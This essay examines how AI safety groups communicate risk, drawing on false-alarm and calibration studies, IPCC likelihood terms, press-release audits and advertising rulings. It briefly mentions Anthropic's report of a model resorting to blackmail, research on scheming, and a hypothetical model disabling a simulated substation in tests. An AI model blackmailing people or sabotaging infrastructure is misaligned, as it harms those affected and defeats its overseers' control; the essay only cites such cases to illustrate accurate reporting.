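When a well-calibrated group warns that a harm has a 10% chance of happening, about nine in ten of those warnings will be false alarms. After ten independent warnings of this kind, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the harms has happened. An audience that remembers ten warnings and no disasters could easily conclude that the group exaggerates.

That conclusion would be premature. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the group is calibrated and that it exaggerates tenfold, so that when it says 10% the true chance is 1%. After one such warning passes without harm, the listener should put the chance that the group exaggerates at 52%. After ten, the listener should put it at 72%, which justifies suspicion but is far from proof.

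People value probabilistic forecasts less when the event doesn't happen. *Weathering Climate Change* reports an experiment in which farmers played games for money, using such forecasts to make decisions. Those who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecasting service.

### Confident people who turn out to be wrong

In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney, Meikle and colleagues asked 444 people to choose a partner for a game of reading emotions from faces. Half read statements in which one candidate claimed to have beaten the vast majority of players in a practice round and the other predicted a below-average score. The rest watched videos in which neither candidate mentioned the practice round, but one sprawled and spoke confidently while the other hunched and spoke softly. Participants rated both candidates from 1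 to 6, learned that both had scored below average, and rated them again. The last column gives the difference between the two candidates' ratings in standard deviations, and a minus sign means people preferred the cautious candidate.

| | Confident candidate | Cautious candidate | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written claims, before the scores | 4.39 | 3.19 | 0.90 |
| Written claims, after the scores | 2.80 | 3.19 | −0.29 |
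| Manner only, before the scores | 4.12 | 3.07 | 0.75 |
| Manner only, after the scores | 2.82 | 2.45 | 0.28 |

Boasting in writing helped a candidate until the scores came out, and then it hurt. The candidate who had predicted a poor score was not hurt by getting one. Confidence shown only through posture and voice remained an advantage, apparently because nobody could connect it to a claim that had proved false.

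The cautious candidate had also predicted the result correctly, so people may have been rewarding accuracy more than modesty. Another of the experiments partly addresses this by having 302 students judge two business advisers who had each been right once and wrong once. One adviser had been confident both times, and the more cautious one only once. Among students who had both seen the advisers and read how confident they were, the confident adviser scored 4.25 to the cautious adviser's 3.45 before the results, and 3.14 to 3.49 afterward. When the two disagreed about a further decision, 68% believed the cautious adviser.

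MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found a similar pattern when people chose which of two opposing witnesses to a car accident to believe. A witness's credibility depended on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, not on confidence or accuracy alone.

Campaigners may therefore be safer giving vague warnings than numbers. If a speaker says gravely that AI "might" kill everyone, events can't easily disprove the claim, as they could if the speaker gave a date. Tenney and colleagues tested tone of voice and posture rather than vague wording, but they expected indirect speech to work the same way.

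### Admitting uncertainty

Many communicators fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Some participants read a plain figure, such as net migration of 101,000 people from the European Union. Others also saw a range (68,000 to 132,000) or a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower.

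Across the four online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in its source by only 0.03. The vaguer sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real BBC News article saw the unemployment rate with or without a range, and the range had no significant effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians. People's views on immigration affected how much they trusted the migration figures but not how they reacted to the uncertainty, which is encouraging for a subject as divisive as AI.

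AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* told readers interested in AI forecasting that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". That is a fair summary for the facts the researchers tested, but those were all about the past or present, and official statisticians had measured most of them. An estimate that AI has a 1 to 50% chance of causing a catastrophe rests largely on judgment, and its range is so wide that people might reasonably ask whether the forecaster knows anything.

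### False alarms with and without a number

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed number of tokens for protection or risk losing 100. Depending on the version, they received the probability of the loss, a recommendation based on it, both or neither. When protection cost 75 tokens, most players took the risk by default. They paid 88% of the time when they saw a probability high enough to justify it, but 62% of the time when they received only a recommendation to pay.

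False alarms made players in all versions less likely to follow later forecasts when doing so meant departing from their default. The effect was at least 50% larger for players who received only recommendations. In a follow-up study, explaining how the recommendations were calculated made little difference. An AI group should therefore not expect "our warning is based on careful research" to substitute for the actual estimate.

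LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, ran a similar test with 354 students who decided on 60 nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and an untreated freeze cost $5,000. The best policy was to salt whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%, but 64% of the warnings under that policy were false alarms. When the harm is much more expensive than the precaution, most of a sensible adviser's warnings will be false alarms.

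LeClerc compared two ways of getting people to follow the advice. Adding the probability of a freeze to the 20% policy made students more likely to follow it and cut their average expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night. Their trust also rose from 2.42 to 2.83 on a six-point scale, though that could have been chance. Warning only when the probability was 30% or above made no significant difference to compliance, cost or trust. But this higher threshold reduced the share of false alarms only from 64% to 60%, so it was a weak test of warning less often. Over the full range that LeClerc tested, from 68% down to 53%, trust rose as false alarms became less common.

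### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after accounting for other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

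Survey results are less consistent. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms responded differently to warnings, but did not perceive false alarms as more frequent. If people stop heeding warnings because they have learned to distrust them, they should have noticed the errors. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern states and found that the actual false alarm ratio predicted neither perceptions nor protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

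One reason may be that nobody officially tells the public when a warning was false. AI groups can't count on that, because critics are eager to publicize the groups' failed predictions. Tornadoes are also familiar, and sheltering for half an hour is a small inconvenience, so people may forgive false tornado warnings more readily than they would a false warning that led to years of restrictions on a useful technology.

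Lim and colleagues cite a study by Ripberger and others in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service. An AI company that gives unwarranted reassurances risks failing to warn the public of a real disaster.

### Fear and AI headlines

Frightening messages persuade people, at least in the short run. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 127 papers, mostly on health, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions or behavior by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The appeals worked better when they included something people could do about the threat. An earlier meta-analysis by Witte and Allen found that strong fear without an effective remedy produced the most defensive reactions, such as denial. This makes Forlini's complaint about Coxon more serious, since ordinary people have nothing comparable to quitting smoking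 that would protect them from a rogue AI. Persuasion right after a message is also weak evidence of how much the audience will trust the speaker after learning that the message was exaggerated.

Marx and Jones's argument that talk of extinction hides present harms is older than the 2026 backlash. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". Hoes and Gilardi tested the argument in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Each participant read five headlines about extinction, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none.

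The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, ratings of how serious the present harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a possible sign that the headlines distracted people from those harms. But the drop narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

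The title is therefore somewhat stronger than the results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction. They also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Senators have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so discussion of extinction could still displace other subjects even if readers can worry about both.

Neither this study nor the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues measured trust in the source of the warning, so neither can show what happens to an AI group's credibility after someone exposes an exaggeration.

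### Warnings that events can't check

Players in Bolton and Katok's game learned the outcome after every round. But listeners would get almost no feedback on a forecast that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. If the catastrophe happened, nobody would be left to judge the forecast, and its absence would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose a listener is evenly split between that forecast and a skeptic's estimate of 0.1%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the listener should think it only 53% likely that the skeptic was right.

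In experiments by Tenney and colleagues, confident people had the advantage until the results came in. For extinction forecasts, the results may never come in, which may favor exaggeration. The cry-wolf studies therefore probably overstate how quickly an audience would punish an inflated extinction forecast.

The same organizations make claims that people can check much sooner, such as summaries of their own reports and short-term forecasts about coding or hacking. People may use these to judge the claims they can't check. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), an error in one part of a witness's testimony damaged their overall credibility, and damaged it more if they had been confident about that part. Those experiments involved individual witnesses, so they don't show whether the public would treat an organization the same way or hold one group's error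 against all the others.

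## Rules for keeping public claims in line with the evidence

In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider explained why an honest researcher might be tempted to exaggerate. Scientists promise to tell the whole truth, he said, including "the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But they also want to prevent a disaster, and for that they need public support and media coverage. So they "have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

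Critics have often quoted the passage without that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon also credited Schneider, in the American Physical Society's newspaper, with the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon reported the error after the issue had gone to press, and the paper gave Schneider space to reply. Schneider wrote that he had been objecting to soundbites, which leave no time for the caveats or the full range of threats. His critics had also ignored his two remedies, which were for scientists to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up their short statements with articles and books for readers who wanted the details.

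The full passage shows that Schneider wasn't recommending exaggeration, but it leaves each scientist to decide how much doubt to mention. That is hard to decide while a reporter waits for a quote, which is a good reason to agree on rules beforehand. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, describes the opposite temptation, a "reverse double ethical bind" in which scientists play down the worst cases because they think people will act only if they have hope.

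### Candor in AI advocacy

Some advocates think they can simplify and choose what to emphasize, as long as everything they say is true. Others think they owe the public the reasons that actually persuaded them. If a campaigner fears that AI could cause human extinction but talks only about deepfakes, listeners can't check the real argument or combine it with what they already know. They may also support a law that stops deepfakes and does nothing about extinction.

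Leahy and Gabe, of the AI company Conjecture, attacked the first position in a post titled "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They had met many people who wanted AI progress to stop but thought this was infeasible, so these people argued publicly for something milder while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Gabe called this hiding one's beliefs.

Their post prompted *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue between two people in the field. One had become more sympathetic to the tactful approach after moving to Washington and hearing secondhand that a congressional office took someone less seriously for mentioning extinction. But this speaker also thought the usual talk of balancing innovation and safety misled officials, because it "doesn't sound like someone who thinks we all might die".

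The other speaker was harsher about evasion, citing Jason Matheny, then head of RAND, who answered "I don't know" when a senator asked how likely apocalyptic risks from AI were and how soon they might come. His answer may have been honest, and the speaker offered no evidence that he had a more definite view. The speaker worried more about advocates who hide their ties to one another, because the public may never trust them again after finding out.

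MIRI has the most explicit policy of candor. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) wrote that it was "simply telling the truth as we know it", partly because it thought only the full message could persuade governments to halt advanced AI development. It accepted that officials might discount its views or stop inviting it. It also planned a detailed online reference to accompany its short popular book, much as Schneider had recommended.

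A new MIRI staff member listed the organization's writing rules in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*. Writers should sound "exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants (and no more)", label their guesses, and never ask for more than they want as a bargaining tactic. The staff member admitted these standards were one reason MIRI had published disappointingly little in the previous six months.

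The evidence that bluntness works is mostly anecdotal. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares described a dinner at which the other guests' boldest warning was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The elected official they were trying to persuade replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry. Soares also reported that five of seven national security professionals MIRI approached strongly praised its book. He acknowledged that this evidence was selective, since most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

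Soares and a friend also drew opposite lessons from the California governor's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend, who had helped write the bill, thought a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary technology regulation because it didn't make the threat of extinction explicit. He conceded that the veto fitted both explanations.

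Tactful advocates reasonably reply that different audiences need different explanations. Nobody can explain to a newcomer in a ten-minute meeting how current chatbots could lead to human extinction. Soares objected to what people say, not their tone, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A reasonable compromise would let a group choose where to start its explanation, but require it to give everyone the same answer when asked what worries it most and how likely it thinks that is.

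Candor alone doesn't keep claims in line with the evidence, because a speaker may sincerely believe something the evidence doesn't support. The remaining rules are meant to address this problem.

### Likelihood words with numbers

The IPCC has the best-developed system for expressing uncertainty. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, revised it after the review that followed the glacier error. They gave each likelihood term a range:

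| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

Authors rate their confidence in a finding separately, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. They have to explain each judgment in the chapter so that readers can trace it to the evidence. Because groups tend to become overconfident, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggested that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them.

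If one finding depends on another, authors should rate the two separately. Under this rule, MIRI would say how likely it thinks companies are to build superintelligence with today's methods, and then how likely that superintelligence would be to kill everyone.

The system is harder to apply to the risk of extinction from AI as a whole. Where evidence is limited and experts disagree, IPCC authors are supposed to say so and not give a probability. "Limited evidence, low agreement" is accurate, but it doesn't help a lawmaker decide how much to spend on prevention. An estimate such as Hubinger's 10% is more useful if the speaker makes clear that it's a personal judgment. Schneider likewise urged scientists who give probabilities to say which are objective and which are subjective.

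Readers often misunderstand probability terms such as "very likely" when they appear without numbers. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. People read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that the authors meant. Even with the IPCC's table of definitions, their estimates were closer to 50% than intended in every sample. When the numbers appeared in the sentence itself, the share of answers within the official range rose from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely".

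Even then, only about 40% of answers across the four terms tested matched the definitions. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma that some people's own views about the climate may have influenced their answers. He has also recommended changing the ranges to match ordinary usage and removing the overlaps, since an event that is 95% likely currently counts as both "likely" and "very likely".

A Canadian climate report uses the same terms, as it explains in *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*. The main drawback is complexity, and Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticizes the IPCC for using separate scales for likelihood, evidence, agreement and confidence. An AI company could adopt only the likelihood scale. If Anthropic had done so, readers would at least know what its change from "very low" to "low" risk meant.

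### Reporting what a test found

Writers can describe present and future dangers in separate sentences, naming the model tested in the first and the forecast date in the second. Readers can easily miss a distinction made in a footnote, like GovAI's. Separating the two makes the message somewhat less urgent, because "later models may help" is less alarming than "AI is helping". Nobody appears to have tested whether readers remember the difference.

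An anecdote should include how many attempts the researchers made, how many times the behavior occurred, and anything they did to provoke it. Anthropic followed this rule more fully in its blackmail report than in the announcement. These details take only a sentence or two, though they make the story less dramatic.

Control groups are much more expensive, because researchers have to recruit and supervise extra participants. But they can change the conclusion, as they did for the 2023 claims about chatbots and biological weapons. Summerfield and colleagues wanted more control groups in research on scheming.

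Preregistration means publicly recording the main measure and the planned analysis before seeing the results. It prevents researchers from trying several measures and announcing the most striking one. Active Site had preregistered its laboratory trial, so it couldn't present the more favorable results on individual tasks as its main finding. Preregistration makes it harder to follow up a surprising result, but researchers can still report one if they label it exploratory.

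### Who approves the press release

Having researchers approve the press release takes little effort, and universities already do it. Approval can catch misunderstandings, but it is a weak defense against exaggeration. Sumner and colleagues noted in 2016 that many of the exaggerations in health news were already in releases that scientists had approved. Researchers also benefit from attention, and they may have overstated the result in the paper itself. Approval would probably work better if the approver had no stake in the study and had to match each claim in the release to a sentence in the paper.

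Adams and colleagues tested edits of this kind in a trial with nine British press offices, which could accept, change or reject them. The researchers suggested weaker wording for causal claims based only on correlations, and direct wording for claims based on experiments. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had tried to align the release's claims with the evidence, and 52% otherwise. The effect was small partly because many of the other releases were already well worded. When the researchers compared releases by their final wording, the figures were 60% for aligned releases and 32% for the rest, but that comparison was not randomized. Like the added caveats, these edits did not measurably reduce coverage.

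Public audits may also help. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) checked press releases from the 20 universities in the 2014 British study and from the journal that published it. The share that overstated causation fell from 28% in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015, just after the study came out. The researchers warned that the drop might be due to chance. The rate had been 19% in 2011, so 2014 may have been a bad year. They also found causal claims in about 40% of the journal articles based on correlations. Comparing a press release with its article would not detect this problem.

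1a3orn's check of GovAI's citations was an audit of this kind. Repeating it every year for the main AI safety groups would mainly require people with time to do the reading.

### Reviewers, corrections and scores

Outside review is most useful when the reviewers can see evidence that the public can't. A biosecurity group could show its hazardous findings to a few cleared experts, who would then publish only whether the findings supported the group's claims. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report suggests that this can work, since METR lowered its opinion of the company's monitoring after seeing the withheld examples. Such reviews take months of expert time, and they are less useful if the organization can veto the result. Someone must also make the authors respond to the reviewers. Nobody did this when the IPCC's reviewers questioned the glacier date.

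A correction should appear promptly and wherever the original claim did. Greenpeace apologized within three months, while the AI Futures Project took more than seven months to clarify its date. Corrections give critics something to quote, so organizations are tempted to make them narrow. Simon withdrew the sentence he had invented, but Schneider complained that the replacement was still out of context.

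Forecasts are easier to check if a group publishes them with dates and probabilities and later scores them. Suppose a group gives ten events a 90% chance each and six of them happen. Its average Brier score is 0.33, where lower is better. If it had said 60% each time, it would have scored 0.24. The exaggerated forecasts score worse even than guessing 50% each time, which would have scored 0.25.

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, and forecasting sites score thousands of predictions. Scoring a group's predictions would show whether it tends to overstate near-term dangers, such as new hacking abilities or job losses. But scoring can't test a forecast of extinction, and a group can improve its average by choosing easy questions.

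### Rules that regulators enforce

Organizations choose whether to follow these rules, but advertising and fundraising codes are harder to avoid. In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority requires advertisers, including charities, to hold evidence for their factual claims. Its code also forbids misleading exaggeration and causing fear without good reason.

In 2010 the ASA ruled against two newspaper advertisements from the British government's climate campaign. The advertisements used nursery rhymes to warn about drought and flooding, and stated without qualification that extreme weather would become more frequent and intense. The ASA found that the government should have been more tentative because, according to the science it relied on, these changes were probable rather than certain.

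A 2015 Friends of the Earth fundraising leaflet led to a case under the same code. The leaflet linked fracking, a method of extracting gas from rock, to cancer and other harms. In January 2017 the ASA closed the case after the group agreed not to repeat the claims. Friends of the Earth then said that the ASA had dropped the case, which the ASA publicly disputed.

The ASA cannot fine anyone. It publishes its decisions and asks media owners to refuse the advertisements, often long after the public has seen them. Britain's Fundraising Regulator has a similar rule against misleading donors by omission, ambiguity or exaggeration, and it too relies mainly on publicity for enforcement. Neither body regulates what a group's director tells a reporter or a parliamentary committee. Both would find it hard to act against a claim that AI "might" kill everyone, because a group that says "might" commits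 itself to little.

American law gives campaign groups more freedom. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that states can sue fundraisers for fraud, but that case concerned false statements about where the money went. A group that sincerely overstates a future danger is very unlikely to lose such a suit. This tolerance is sensible because a government that could punish exaggerated warnings could also punish accurate ones that embarrassed it.

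### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose a company tests its model with safeguards off, and the model disables a simulated electrical substation in 4 of 20 attempts. The company's researchers estimate a 5% chance that AI will cause a national blackout by 2030. The press office drafts a sentence, and an editor corrects it in three steps.

| Change | Sentence |
|---|---|
| First draft | AI can now shut down the power grid at will, and experts warn that a nationwide blackout is only a matter of time. |
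| Say what the model did | AI can now disable a simulated substation, and experts warn that a nationwide blackout is only a matter of time. |
| Add the rate and the condition | With safeguards off, AI disabled a simulated substation in 4 of 20 tests, and experts warn that a nationwide blackout is only a matter of time. |
| Say who is forecasting, how likely it is and by when | With safeguards off, AI disabled a simulated substation in 4 of 20 tests. We put the chance of an AI-caused national blackout by 2030 at 5%. |

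The final version is only three words longer than the first. It is less exciting, but readers can ask how realistic the simulation was, and in 2030 they can check whether the blackout happened. The company should keep the number even if it also describes the likelihood in words. On the IPCC's scale, a 5% chance is "very unlikely", which would reassure many readers, even though a 1 in 20 chance of a national blackout would justify spending a lot to prevent it.
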